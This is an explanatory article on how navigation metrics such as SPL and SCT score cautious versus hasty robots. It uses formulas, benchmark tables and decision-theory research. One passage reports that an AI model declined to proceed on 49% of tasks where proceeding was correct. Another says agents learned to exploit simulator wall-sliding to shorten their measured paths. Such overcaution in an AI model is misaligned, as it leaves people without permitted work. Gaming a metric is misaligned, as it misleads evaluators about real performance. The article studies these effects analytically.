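# Do efficiency-weighted success metrics penalize caution in embodied agents?

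## What are efficiency-weighted success metrics, and what counts as caution?

An efficiency-weighted success metric gives a robot or simulated agent full credit for finishing a task only if it took a short route or finished quickly. Researchers use such metrics mainly to compare navigation systems. For example, two robots might be driving to the same kitchen. One goes straight there and brushes the edge of a table. The other stops in front of the table, turns its camera to look, and goes around with half a metre to spare. Both reach the kitchen, but the field's standard metric gives the robot that hit the table a higher score and does not penalize the contact. Whether that is a defect depends on how the metric works and how people use it.

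### Episodes, success and the stop action

Benchmarks test agents in episodes. In each episode, the agent starts at a set position with a goal, which may be a coordinate, a type of object or a written instruction. The episode ends when the agent declares that it has finished or runs out of steps. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that robots following written directions are usually counted as successful if they stop within three metres of the target.

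Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended that every agent have a special action for declaring that it has finished. They called this action DONE, and most later benchmarks call it STOP. They also recommended that evaluators judge the agent's position only when it takes that action. Some earlier protocols had counted a success as soon as the agent came near the goal, and they objected that an agent could "merely stumble upon the goal" without registering that it had arrived. For goals at a point or an object, they suggested a default margin of twice the agent's body width, measured along the walkable route so that a robot on the wrong side of a wall does not count as close. For object search, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, added that the agent must stop somewhere from which the object is, or could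 be, in view.

None of these conditions concerns what the agent touched on the way, so the robot that brushed the table has succeeded. Collision-free success is a stricter test that requires reaching the goal without touching anything. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (Bae, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports both success rates and uses their ratio as its main measure of task-level safety. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test of robot policies in RoboCasa, a simulator of household kitchens, in which 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

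### SPL and SCT

Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL, is the metric that Anderson and colleagues proposed. A single episode earns

$$\text{SPL} = S\,\frac{L}{\max(P,L)}$$

and an agent's SPL on a benchmark is the average of these values over all episodes, failures included. Here $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $L$ is the shortest possible distance from start to goal, and $P$ is the distance the agent actually travelled. The $\max$ keeps any episode from earning more than 1. Say the shortest route to the kitchen is 8 metres. The robot that brushed the table travelled 8 metres and scores 8/8 = 1; the robot that went round travelled 10 and scores 8/10 = 0.8. Its pause to look was free, because SPL counts only distance (a quirk that Batra and colleagues list among the metric's known issues).

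The formula compares the agent's path with a reference path, the shortest path, of length $L$. This comparison is very demanding in a search task. *StopWatch* (2026) notes that the shortest path assumes an agent that already knows where the object is, so exploration lowers the score even when no agent could have found the object without it.

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, kept the structure and replaced distance with time. For one episode,

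$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C,T)}$$

where $C$ is the time the agent took and $T$ is the shortest time in which a robot with its dynamics (its top speed and the way it turns) could have reached the goal. At 0.25 metres per second, the top speed in their simulations, 8 metres takes at least 32 seconds. If the first robot needed 40 seconds it scores 32/40 = 0.8. If the careful one needed 64, counting the pause, it scores 32/64 = 0.5.

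Yokoyama and colleagues introduced SCT to give robots that steer in smooth curves more credit than robots that halt every time they turn, a motive unrelated to caution. In a real apartment, their curving robot reached the goal in 48 seconds on average and the halting one in 74. On a scale of 0 to 100, the halting robot scored slightly higher on SPL, 91 to 89, because its paths were a little shorter, but the curving robot scored higher on SCT, 57 to 37.

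SCT does penalize caution, though, because of how it computes $T$. Its planner searches for a collision-free route and assumes top forward speed along every arc. The ideal run may pivot on the spot, but it never slows down near something fragile, so a robot that does slow down exceeds the ideal time by exactly the time that slowing down adds. *Hydra-Nav* (2026) uses a related metric that weights success by total operating time, so it also penalizes the time the robot's AI model spends reasoning before it moves.

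### Why one number, and why this one

By 2018, research groups working on navigation defined and scored tasks so differently that nobody could say which system was better. Anderson and colleagues called this a "kaleidoscope of incompatible experimental methodologies" and formed a working group from universities and industrial laboratories to fix it. They followed the example of computer vision, where shared tasks and measures had accompanied rapid progress. They wanted "a single summary measure" that could serve as the main basis for comparing agents, capturing the most important aspects of performance while staying simple enough to interpret. Their third recommendation was to adopt SPL as that measure.

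The group encouraged researchers to report auxiliary measures next to SPL, including the number of infractions, such as contact with obstacles, and the actuation time and energy that the agent spent. These measures do not affect SPL itself, so a reader who ranks agents by SPL will not see that one brushed a table unless the results also report contact.

Combining success and route efficiency into one number also hides which of them changed. In an example from Anderson and colleagues, an agent that takes perfect routes but fails half its episodes has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary. Many people would rather have the second agent in their home. SPL equals the success rate multiplied by the average route efficiency of the successful runs, so dividing SPL by the success rate recovers that efficiency.

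SPL is still in standard use eight years after its introduction. *OdorSpaces* (2026), a benchmark in which agents track a smell to its source, uses it as the primary metric. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it for frontier AI models that navigate Minecraft reconstructions of real places, visiting named locations in order. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, but their SPL scores were 53.7 and 50.4. Dividing SPL by success rate shows that Astra's successes earned about 63% of full credit on average and Opus's about 68%, which helps explain why Astra's lead is smaller on SPL. These figures don't show whether Astra's extra distance came from caution, since getting lost also lengthens a path.

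### Four forms of caution

Caution here means accepting more time, a longer path or lower task success to reduce the chance of harm or error. It takes four forms.

Checking means gathering information before acting on a guess, for example by looking a second time or by testing a planned movement against known obstacles. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a task similar to the kitchen scene, in which a robot arm has to put a carton of orange juice in a basket without touching a wine bottle. One agent mentions the bottle in its reasoning but then plans the shortest path at grasp height, which goes through the bottle. The other tests every route before the arm moves and avoids the bottle. On the next leg, where the bottle is not in the way, the direct route passes the same test and the arm takes it. Checking can also do harm. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*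 (2026) observes that the actions a robot takes to gather information require time and impose physical and human burdens.

Slowing or waiting leaves more time to react and makes any impact gentler. Factories routinely use such precautions. The catalogue entry for the international safety standard on industrial robot cells, iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, lists speed limits, protective stops and minimum separation distances among the topics the standard covers.

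Detouring means taking a longer route to gain clearance. The sensible amount of clearance depends on what the robot is passing. Bae and colleagues built 625 simulated kitchen scenarios based on this idea. They keep the route and the room fixed and change only the obstacle, so the robot passes a baby in one run and a trash bin in another. They expect the robot to move more slowly and keep more distance near the baby. They also expect it to be less cautious near the bin, because equal caution towards everything would waste time without improving safety.

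A robot can be cautious by asking a person to decide or by declining the task. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a language model proposes plans, and a statistical procedure keeps enough of them to include the right one at a rate the user has chosen. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to pick one. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe robots that refuse a harmful request, ask a clarifying question when information is missing, or escalate to a human when they cannot handle a situation safely. A robot may also go ahead under explicit safety constraints, which often means using one of the other forms of caution. A robot that declines does not complete the task, so it scores zero on SPL and SCT, the same as a robot that got lost.

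That zero is wrong if the task was dangerous, but it is right if the robot was needlessly cautious, which is common. Of the sixteen reference models that Cui and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5.5 made the most fully correct decisions, yet it chose something else on 49% of the single-image tasks where the right answer was to proceed. Caution as defined above can therefore be misplaced, so a lower score for a cautious run is not always unfair. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) proposes judging a robot's requests for help by whether they improve outcomes and by how much time and human attention they use.

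### Three meanings of "penalize"

The claim that a metric penalizes caution can mean that it scores a cautious run lower than a careless run to the same goal, that it ranks a cautious agent below a careless one across a whole benchmark, or that training or selecting agents on it makes them less careful. These claims are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence.

The difference in score between two individual runs can be calculated from the formula, the reference path and their trajectories, as with the scores of 1 and 0.8 in the kitchen example.

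Whether a more cautious agent ranks higher or lower has to be measured, because an agent that checks more may also fail less, and each rescued episode adds to the average. *I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the navigation policy OmniNav on its own and then inside a larger agent that plans the steps, verifies that each step is complete before moving on, and can replan up to three times. Any movement for verification or recovery counts towards path length. The last column below is SPL divided by success rate.

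| Task | Success (%), alone → with checks | SPL (%), alone → with checks | Efficiency of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a building | 29.0 → 45.5 | 18.3 → 29.6 | 0.63 → 0.65 |
| Enter a building | 14.5 → 51.0 | 10.3 → 30.8 | 0.71 → 0.60 |
| Find an object | 38.0 → 40.5 | 35.7 → 32.3 | 0.94 → 0.80 |

In the task of entering a building, the checking agent's successful runs were less efficient on average, but its SPL was still triple the other agent's because it succeeded much more often. In the task of finding an object, it succeeded slightly more often but had a lower SPL, so the better agent on that task depends on whether they are ranked by success rate or SPL. *FiLM-Nav* (2025) reports that SPL is the primary ranking metric in the Habitat Challenge, a series of contests for simulated navigation agents. The comparison does not isolate the effect of checking, because the checking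 agent also plans and retries, and the two agents succeeded on different sets of episodes. It does show that an agent can be less efficient in its successful runs and still rank higher on SPL.

The claim that efficiency-weighted metrics train agents to be hasty is the hardest to support. Yokoyama and colleagues kept the version of each agent with the best SCT on a validation set, and they describe earlier work that scaled the agent's final reward by its SPL. These uses could favour haste, but testing for an effect would require comparing agents that differ only in whether the metric shaped them, and measuring how often they touch things, how much room they leave and how fast they pass people. A careful agent's low rank is not evidence of this effect, because a laboratory can train an agent on some other reward and compute SPL only once the agent is finished.

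## How many points does each kind of caution cost, and when does it earn them back?

How much a precaution lowers a score depends on whether it adds distance, time or actions, because each metric counts only some of these. For example, suppose a robot has to drive 10 metres in a straight line to a goal it already faces. With the settings Yokoyama and colleagues used in simulation, its top speed is 0.25 metres per second and its top turning speed is 10 degrees per second, so the fastest possible run takes 40 seconds.

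### The price of each precaution

The table below scores this run on SPL, on SCT and on two relatives of SPL. The first is success weighted by number of actions, or SNA, which Chen, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation*, used for agents that search for the source of a sound. It divides the smallest number of actions that could have reached the goal by the number the agent took. The second is SoftSPL, which *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents* (2020) introduced to give credit for partial progress. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) gives the formula, which for one episode is

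$$\text{SoftSPL} = \left(1-\frac{d_T}{d_0}\right)\frac{L}{\max(P,L)}$$

where $d_0$ is the distance to the goal at the start and $d_T$ the distance that remains at the end. For SNA, the table assumes that one forward action covers 0.25 metres and one turning action covers 10 degrees, so the ideal run takes 40 actions.

| What the robot does | SPL | SCT | SNA | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives straight to the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
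| Turns a full circle to look round, then drives | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Pauses for 10 seconds | 1.00 | 0.80 | – | 1.00 |
| Drives at half speed | 1.00 | 0.50 | – | 1.00 |
| Takes a detour of 2 metres | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Asks a person, waits 30 seconds, then drives | 1.00 | 0.57 | – | 1.00 |
| Stops halfway and hands over to a person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Declines at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

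The dashes mark things that the usual simulated agent cannot do. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent with the common set of four actions: move forward, turn left, turn right and stop. Stopping ends the episode, so this agent cannot wait, slow down or ask. The agents of Yokoyama and colleagues also ended their run whenever they set both speeds to zero, and only the version with fifteen actions could move forward at less than full speed. On benchmarks like these, the agent's action set largely rules out two of the four forms of caution, however the run is scored.

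SPL penalizes some kinds of caution but not all. It deducts nothing for looking, pausing or driving slowly, 17 points out of 100 for the wide detour, and all 100 for declining the task.

Under SCT, every precaution in the table lowers the score, and the second look lowers it almost as much as driving the whole route at half speed. The look is a full turn, which takes 36 seconds, long enough for the robot to drive 9 metres. But much of this loss comes from the slow turning speed of 10 degrees per second. When Yokoyama and colleagues moved to a real robot, they raised the turning speed to 30 degrees per second because the robot hardly moved at 10. At that speed, a full turn takes 12 seconds, and a run with the same look scores 40/52 = 0.77.

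SNA similarly depends on the turn angle. The 2020 Habitat contest that Batra and colleagues describe used 30-degree turns, up from 10 degrees in earlier contests. A full circle therefore takes 12 actions instead of 36, which raises the agent's SNA on this route from 0.53 to 0.77, although the agent looks at exactly the same things.

The detour lowers the first three metrics by the same amount only if the robot can curve smoothly. If the robot has to stop to turn and makes the detour in two straight legs, it also spends about 10 seconds turning, and its SCT falls to 0.69.

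SoftSPL is the only one of the four that gives partial credit to a robot that gets halfway and then hands over. But it gives the same 0.50 to a robot that drives halfway and crashes, because it measures progress only by where the run ended. SoftSPL can be much higher than SPL. The agent in *Integrating Egocentric Localization*, which estimated its own position from its camera, succeeded in 53.5% of episodes and had an SPL of 0.508 but a SoftSPL of 0.813. It usually got close to the goal, but often stopped slightly outside the allowed margin.

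### Time limits

Benchmarks also limit how long an episode may last. Unlike a gradual discount, a time limit does not penalize delays until the agent reaches it, and then the agent loses all credit for the episode. Yokoyama and colleagues stopped their agents after 500 steps of one second each, so an agent on the 10-metre route had 460 steps to spare, enough for twelve full turns.

Other limits are much tighter. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026), a benchmark for agents that move through a building to answer questions about it, sets the limit at three times the length of the reference run. On the 10-metre route, that limit would be 120 seconds. A robot that drives at half speed and looks round once needs 116 seconds and finishes in time. If it also pauses for 10 seconds, it exceeds the limit and scores zero. The BARN Challenge, a contest for small ground robots, clips its time score, so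 differences in speed outside a set range don't affect the score.

A tight limit is hardest on agents that combine several precautions, each of which would fit within the limit on its own. It also makes the penalty for caution unpredictable, because the agent may not know how long the reference run is and so can't tell how much time it has left to be careful.

### Known problems with SPL

Batra and colleagues published a list of four problems with SPL that they thought specialists understood but others might not. All four affect caution.

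The free turning in the table is one of them. They point out that an agent could turn a full circle before it moves and assemble a panorama of the room without losing any credit. Its SPL goes up if the panorama saves it from even one wrong turn, and is otherwise unchanged.

Several researchers have treated turning without penalty as a loophole and closed it. *Out of the Box* (2021) describes tests of a real robot in which the researchers computed SPL from the number of steps, in order to penalize "purposeless rotations". *ADAPT* (2026), on robots that navigate unlit factories, reports SNA alongside SPL because an agent may turn repeatedly on the spot, or keep trying to drive into an obstacle, without adding any distance. Counting actions penalizes both, but it doesn't distinguish purposeless rotations from useful ones. Each blocked attempt to move forward uses an action, so one bump on the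 10-metre route lowers SNA from 1 to 40/41, or about 0.98. A full look round lowers SNA as much as 36 bumps.

SPL also scores all failures equally. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the success margin gets zero, and so does one that never leaves the start. A robot that stops because a child is in the way gets the same zero as one that hits the child and cannot continue.

Batra and colleagues also object that SPL penalizes a detour much more on short routes than on long ones. The routes in their contest ranged from 1 to 30 metres. An extra metre lowers a perfect SPL to 0.50 on the shortest of these, 0.91 on a 10-metre route and 0.97 on the longest. Going round a sleeping dog adds about the same distance to any trip, so SPL penalizes this precaution most on short errands between neighbouring rooms. Two benchmarks with different route lengths therefore penalize the same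 behaviour by different amounts, and Batra and colleagues warn against comparing SPL between them.

Their remaining complaint is that SPL varies a lot between test runs, even when the agent takes nearly identical paths, because each episode either succeeds or fails. Researchers therefore need many episodes for a reliable estimate. This works against cautious agents in particular. A longer path lowers the score a little in every successful episode, so the penalty shows up after a few runs, but the benefit is avoiding an occasional failure, which takes many more episodes to detect. If caution raises the success rate from 95% to 99%, the standard error of that difference is about 2.4 points in a test of 100 episodes for each agent, so a real improvement of 4 points could easily look like noise.

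Yokoyama and colleagues objected to SPL for a different reason. The shortest path is often not the fastest, since it bends sharply round obstacles and a moving robot has to brake for sharp bends. SPL therefore rewards tight turns regardless of how well they suit the robot. In their simulations, as in their apartment test, which agent ranked higher depended on the metric. On the episodes that all their agents completed, the halting agent led on SPL, 95 to 92, and a curving one led on SCT, 94 to 72.

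*Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (Krantz, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same reversal in agents that follow written directions. One agent chose a point up to 2.75 metres away and drove straight to it. Another moved 25 centimetres at a time, deciding again after each step, and needed about 33 actions per route instead of 8. The short steps let it follow the shortest path more closely, so it had the higher SPL. But the researchers estimated that on a real robot it would average 2.6 centimetres per second, compared with 6.9 for the first agent, and its SCT was 11, compared with 23. An agent that stops often to reconsider can therefore do well on SPL and badly on SCT.

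### Why keeping clear of corners is expensive

The preference for tight turns follows from the reference path. LaValle, in *Shortest-Path Roadmaps* (2020), explains that looking for the shortest path is "in direct conflict with maximum clearance" because the shortest way past an obstacle touches its corner. Any path that leaves a gap at the corner can be shortened by narrowing the gap, so planners have to allow contact to define a shortest path. They then move the path out by a tiny amount for actual use.

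Simulators usually account for the robot's width by shrinking the free space on their map, so the reference path puts the side of the robot against the corner, with no gap. A robot that keeps any distance from a corner must therefore travel further than the reference path.

The extra distance depends on where the robot makes room. On a straight 10-metre route, heading directly to a point half a metre to one side of the midpoint and then directly to the goal adds 5 centimetres, for an SPL of 0.995. The extra length is roughly $d^2/5$ metres for a sidestep of $d$ metres, so small sidesteps barely lower SPL.

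Keeping clear of a wall lowers SPL more at a corner than on a straight path. Suppose the 10 metres consist of 5 metres along a wall, a right-angled turn round its end, and 5 metres along the next side. Passing the corner with half a metre to spare adds about 73 centimetres, fourteen times as much as a half-metre sidestep, and lowers SPL to 0.93. The extra length at a corner is about 1.4 times the clearance, whereas for small sidesteps it grows with the square of the clearance and so stays very small. The corner is also where the robot has the poorest view of what is coming.

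The formula also penalizes the first metres of a detour most. A robot that travels $x$ metres more than the shortest distance $L$ scores $L/(L+x)$. On a 10-metre route, the first extra metre lowers the score by 9.1 points, the second by 7.6 and the tenth by 2.6. The same cautious detour therefore lowers the score less for a robot that already wanders than for one that follows the shortest path closely.

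### The break-even rule

A precaution can earn back its cost by preventing failures, and it is possible to work out how many it has to prevent. Take a hasty agent that succeeds in a share $s_h$ of episodes and always follows the shortest path. Its SPL is simply $s_h$. A careful agent succeeds in a share $s_c$, and its successful paths are $k$ times as long, so its SPL is $s_c/k$. The careful agent scores higher only if

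$$\frac{s_c}{k} > s_h, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k < \frac{s_c}{s_h}.$$

The ratio of path lengths has to be smaller than the ratio of success rates. If the hasty agent does not take the shortest path either, the rule stays the same, with $k$ as the careful agent's path length divided by the hasty agent's. (When detours vary between episodes, the exact comparison uses each agent's average efficiency, $L/P$, over its successful runs.)

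No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so $k$ can never exceed $1/s_h$. This puts a ceiling on the detour that can pay for itself, even if it prevents every single failure:

| Success rate of the hasty agent | Longest detour that can pay | On a 10-metre route |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 10 m |
| 80% | 25% | 2.5 m |
| 90% | 11% | 1.1 m |
| 95% | 5.3% | 53 cm |
| 98% | 2.0% | 20 cm |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 cm |

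The same reasoning applies to SCT, with time in place of distance. The scores in the first table therefore also show how low the hasty agent's success rate must be before a precaution can raise the average score. A precaution that lowers a successful run to 0.80, like the 10-second pause under SCT, can help only if the hasty agent succeeds less than 80% of the time. A full look round can help only if the hasty agent succeeds less than 53% of the time.

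As agents improve, a precaution can add less distance before it lowers SPL. When Anderson and colleagues proposed SPL, they called it "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex, unfamiliar buildings. If an agent takes direct routes and succeeds half the time, a precaution that prevents every failure could double the length of its path without lowering its SPL. A year later, Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent that failed about once in 1,000 episodes and came within 3% of the shortest path in buildings it had never seen. It had no map, but it had a depth camera and was given its exact position. For that agent, a precaution that adds more than a centimetre to a 10-metre path must lower SPL, even if it prevents every failure. Wijmans and colleagues called SPL "a highly punitive metric" because a perfect score allows no exploration or other deviation from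 the shortest path.

Agents score much better when they are careful only where they need to be. Suppose 10 of every 100 routes pass through an awkward doorway where the hasty agent fails half the time, and it succeeds on the rest. Its SPL is 0.95. A second agent always takes a route 20% longer and never fails, and it scores 0.83. A third takes the longer route only to avoid the doorway, also never fails, and scores 0.98. The break-even rule applies to each group of episodes separately, so a detour of up to 100% could be worthwhile at the doorway. In this example, taking the longer route every time lowers SPL, while taking it only when needed raises SPL, which is what most users would want. But this gain depends on the agent recognizing the doorway and on haste leading to failure there.

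### Collisions that do not count

That last condition often does not hold. Under the rule, caution gets credit only if it raises the success rate. If a collision neither ends the episode nor makes it a failure, avoiding the collision does not change the success rate, so $s_c/s_h$ equals 1. Any extra distance then lowers SPL, and a precaution that adds no distance leaves it unchanged.

Many simulators let an agent that drives into a wall at an angle slide along it and carry on, and some still do. Batra and colleagues describe how agents learned to exploit this, with measured paths that seemed to cut through walls. Contact can then raise SPL by making the path shorter. Their 2020 contest disabled sliding.

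In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) measured how much this setting matters. They ran published agents that follow written directions through 1,839 episodes in scanned buildings, once with sliding and once with blocking. With blocking, an agent that drives into something stays where it is. With sliding, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact, depending on the agent. Success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points with blocking. Of the papers they surveyed that report standard results on this task, only three state which setting the researchers used.

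They then added a guard to the agents without retraining them. Before each forward step, the guard checks the depth camera for anything within 5 centimetres of where the robot would end up, and checks a record of places where the robot has already got stuck. If either check fails, the guard turns the robot to the nearest clear heading, moves it one step and returns control to the agent. This combines checking with a very small detour, so the experiment is nearly a direct test of the break-even rule. Each cell below gives the percentage without the guard, then with it.

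| Agent | On contact | Success | SPL | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | slides | 64.6 → 63.8 | 55.5 → 55.2 | 37.7 → 50.1 |
| ETP-R1 | is blocked | 50.5 → 57.4 | 43.3 → 49.7 | 29.1 → 39.2 |
| ETPNav | slides | 56.9 → 56.3 | 49.1 → 48.9 | 34.0 → 45.4 |
| ETPNav | is blocked | 41.5 → 52.2 | 36.4 → 45.7 | 28.3 → 37.9 |
| StreamVLN | slides | 56.0 → 56.7 | 49.4 → 49.8 | 34.4 → 42.5 |
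| StreamVLN | is blocked | 27.7 → 50.1 | 25.2 → 44.0 | 22.8 → 29.7 |
| CMA | slides | 30.2 → 29.6 | 28.3 → 27.2 | 17.8 → 21.9 |
| CMA | is blocked | 12.1 → 24.7 | 11.5 → 22.4 | 9.3 → 12.7 |

With sliding, the guard reduced contact in every agent's runs and barely changed SPL. For ETP-R1, the share of all runs that reached the goal without contact rose from 38% to 50%, while SPL fell by 0.3 points. Someone comparing the two versions by SPL would see no reason to install the guard. With blocking, the guard raised SPL by 6 to 19 points for these four agents, because contact caused failures and the guard prevented them.

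Pham and colleagues also ran ETP-R1 with only the part of the guard that records where the robot got stuck. This part stops the robot from pushing against the same obstacle again but cannot prevent the first contact. Success was 57.6% and SPL 49.5, practically the same as with the full guard, but the collision-free success rate was 29.1%, no better than with no guard. Adding the depth check, which looks ahead for obstacles, raised collision-free success by 10 points and SPL by only 0.2. This suggests that blocking doesn't fix the problem, because even with blocking, SPL rose when the agent got unstuck but barely changed when it avoided hitting things in the first place.

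The experiment also has a result in SPL's favour. Doubling the guard's safety margin to 10 centimetres raised collision-free success by another 8 points and SPL by 1.4. Both rose because, at a success rate of 57%, there were still many failures to prevent. However, the experiment's measure of contact only records that the simulator cut a movement short, not how hard the robot hit or what it hit.

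By contrast, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, lists SPL among its behavioural safety metrics because inefficient paths may go together with unsafe behaviour. A robot that strays far from the ideal route is often lost, and a lost robot may well be dangerous. Pham and colleagues' results give this little support. With blocking, OmniNav had the most efficient successful runs of the five agents for which they report SPL, at 96% of full credit, but also the largest share of successes with contact, at 48%. ETP-R1 had the least efficient, at 86%, and the second-largest share with contact, at 42%. StreamVLN was in the middle on efficiency and had the smallest share with contact, at 18%. Five agents are too few to establish a trend, but in this group path efficiency did not reliably predict more or less contact.

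### Two robots and the price of a collision

When a collision does end the run, SPL counts it as one failure. Whether that is enough depends on the harm. Imagine a hasty robot that takes the shortest path, succeeds in 95% of its runs and collides in the other 5%. A careful robot succeeds in 99% and collides in 1%, but travels 20% further. The careful robot has a fifth as many collisions. Their SPL scores are

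$$\text{hasty: } 0.95 \qquad\qquad \text{careful: } \frac{0.99}{1.2} = 0.825$$

and the hasty robot wins easily. By the break-even rule, the careful robot could have won only with a detour below 0.99/0.95, or about 4.2%.

Now let each collision cost an additional amount $c$, measured in perfect successful runs, on top of the credit the robot loses by failing. The careful robot is better overall if

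$$0.825 - 0.01c > 0.95 - 0.05c,$$

which means $c > 0.125/0.04$, or about 3.1. If one collision is worse than losing the benefit of about three successful errands, the careful robot is the better one to own, and SPL ranks the two in the wrong order.

Avoiding a bump against a sofa may not be worth three errands, in which case the SPL ranking would be right, but avoiding a spilled pan of hot oil or a collision with a toddler is worth far more. The threshold also depends on the length of the detour. If the careful robot travelled only 10% further, its SPL would be 0.90 and the threshold would fall to 1.25 runs.

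This calculation assumes, as SPL does, that a trip 20% longer is worth a sixth less. Few people would value a delivered cup of tea that way. A user who cares only that the tea arrives would prefer the careful robot, which succeeds 99% of the time rather than 95%, even if collisions did no harm. Some alternative scoring rules include a penalty such as $c$ in the score, which at least forces benchmark designers to choose a number.

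### How large the detours are in practice

A detour of 20% is an assumption, and some evidence suggests that sensible detours are much smaller. Krantz and colleagues faced a similar worry in *Vision-and-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2020), which introduced VLN-CE, the benchmark of written directions from which Pham and colleagues took their episodes. The directions describe routes between fixed viewpoints, and these routes are not always the shortest, so an agent that followed the directions might score lower than one that ignored them and took a shortcut.

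To see how much lower, they calculated the SPL of an ideal agent that takes the shortest path through every waypoint on the described route. It scored 0.968 over the whole benchmark and 0.959 on the buildings set aside for validation. Following the instructions therefore lowered SPL by 3 to 4 points, the same effect as making the path about 3% to 4% longer. They concluded that SPL was still valid, both for evaluation and as a training objective.

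Agents on this benchmark can easily make up for a loss of that size. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and lengthens its paths by 4.3% only needs to raise its success rate to 62.6% to score higher than before. In the tests with sliding, Pham and colleagues' best agent succeeded 67.5% of the time, so its success rate had room to rise by far more than 2.6 points.

The ideal agent still took the shortest path between waypoints, even at corners, and never had to go round a person or an open dishwasher. Its score therefore measures only the points lost by following directions, and keeping clear of things would lose more. The corner example above gives a rough idea of how much more that might be. Leaving half a metre of room at one right-angled turn lengthened a 10-metre route by 7%, about twice what the instructed waypoints added. An agent that fails in a third of its episodes could make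 up that loss by turning one failure in seven into a success. The near-perfect agent of Wijmans and colleagues has too few failures to make it up this way.

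## What does research on people and animals say about trading speed for accuracy?

People and animals usually make more accurate decisions when they take longer, so their success rate depends on the time they spend. The break-even rule treats the two as separate quantities. Psychologists call this dependence the speed-accuracy tradeoff and have measured it for over a century. They have also built scores that combine accuracy and time into one number, much as SPL combines success and path length, and have tested how careful people score on them.

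### Deciding when to stop looking

In most current theories, a decision maker accumulates evidence from one noisy observation after another and answers when the total reaches a threshold. A low threshold gives faster answers but more errors, because a few misleading observations are enough to reach it.

In *Regulation of the decision threshold by the locus coeruleus* (2026), lights flash to the left and right of a rat, and about 75% of the flashes come from the side with the reward. The rat can choose a side at any time. A flash on the left is three times as likely if the reward is on the left, so it multiplies the odds that the reward is there by three, and a flash on the right divides those odds by three. An ideal observer that waits for odds of 9 to 1 therefore answers once one side is two flashes ahead.

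| Odds required | Lead in flashes | Correct answers | Average number of flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 | 75% | 1 |
| 9 to 1 | 2 | 90% | 3.2 |
| 27 to 1 | 3 | 96.4% | 5.6 |
| 81 to 1 | 4 | 98.8% | 7.8 |

Each step up takes a little over two more flashes and adds less accuracy than the step before. Real rats' behavior is more variable than this. The 32 rats in the experiment performed more than 514,000 trials and answered correctly 75.8% of the time, with a median response time of 0.95 seconds. Most of them were more accurate when they waited longer.

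The ideal observer is following the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald, Alan Turing and others developed independently in the 1940s. After each observation $y_i$, the test updates the ratio of how likely the evidence is under two hypotheses, and it continues only while

$$Z_2 < \frac{p_1(y_1)}{p_2(y_1)}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_1(y_n)}{p_2(y_n)} < Z_1.$$

For any given error rate, no other method needs fewer observations on average than this test. This is true for any bounds $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, so it does not determine how careful to be, which depends on how bad an error would be.

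### How long it pays to deliberate

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, worked out the best threshold for several ways of paying the decision maker. They used the drift-diffusion model, a continuous version of the same test. Evidence drifts towards the right answer at a rate $A$ while noise of strength $c$ pushes it about, and the decision ends when the total is a distance $z$ from its starting point in either direction. The error rate and average decision time are

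$$ER=\frac{1}{1+e^{2Az/c^2}},\qquad DT=\frac{z}{A}\tanh\!\left(\frac{Az}{c^2}\right),$$

so a higher threshold $z$ means fewer errors and longer decisions. If each correct answer earns one reward, the number of rewards per second is

$$RR=\frac{1-ER}{DT+T_0+D+ER\cdot D_p}.$$

Here $T_0$ is the time taken by seeing and moving, $D$ is the pause before the next question, and $D_p$ is an extra wait after an error. Exactly one threshold is best, and it rises as any of these delays gets longer.

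Suppose that $A$ and $c$ are both 1 and that $T_0$ and $D$ add up to 2 seconds. Solving for the best threshold gives these results:

| Extra wait after an error | Best average decision time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 s | 21% |
| 2 seconds | 0.73 s | 12% |
| 8 seconds | 1.30 s | 5% |
| 30 seconds | 1.99 s | 1.6% |
| 1 hour | 4.4 s | 0.014% |

When errors add no extra wait, a person who decides in 0.37 seconds earns about 20 rewards a minute, and a person with the same eyesight who takes 1.30 seconds earns about 17. If each error adds an 8-second wait and neither person changes their behaviour, the slower person earns more, at about 15 rewards a minute compared with about 12 for the faster person.

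In the last row of the table, an error that wastes an hour warrants only about four seconds of thought, because in this model each further observation cuts the odds of an error by a constant factor on average. Even a large time penalty for errors therefore does not justify deliberating indefinitely, as long as useful evidence keeps arriving.

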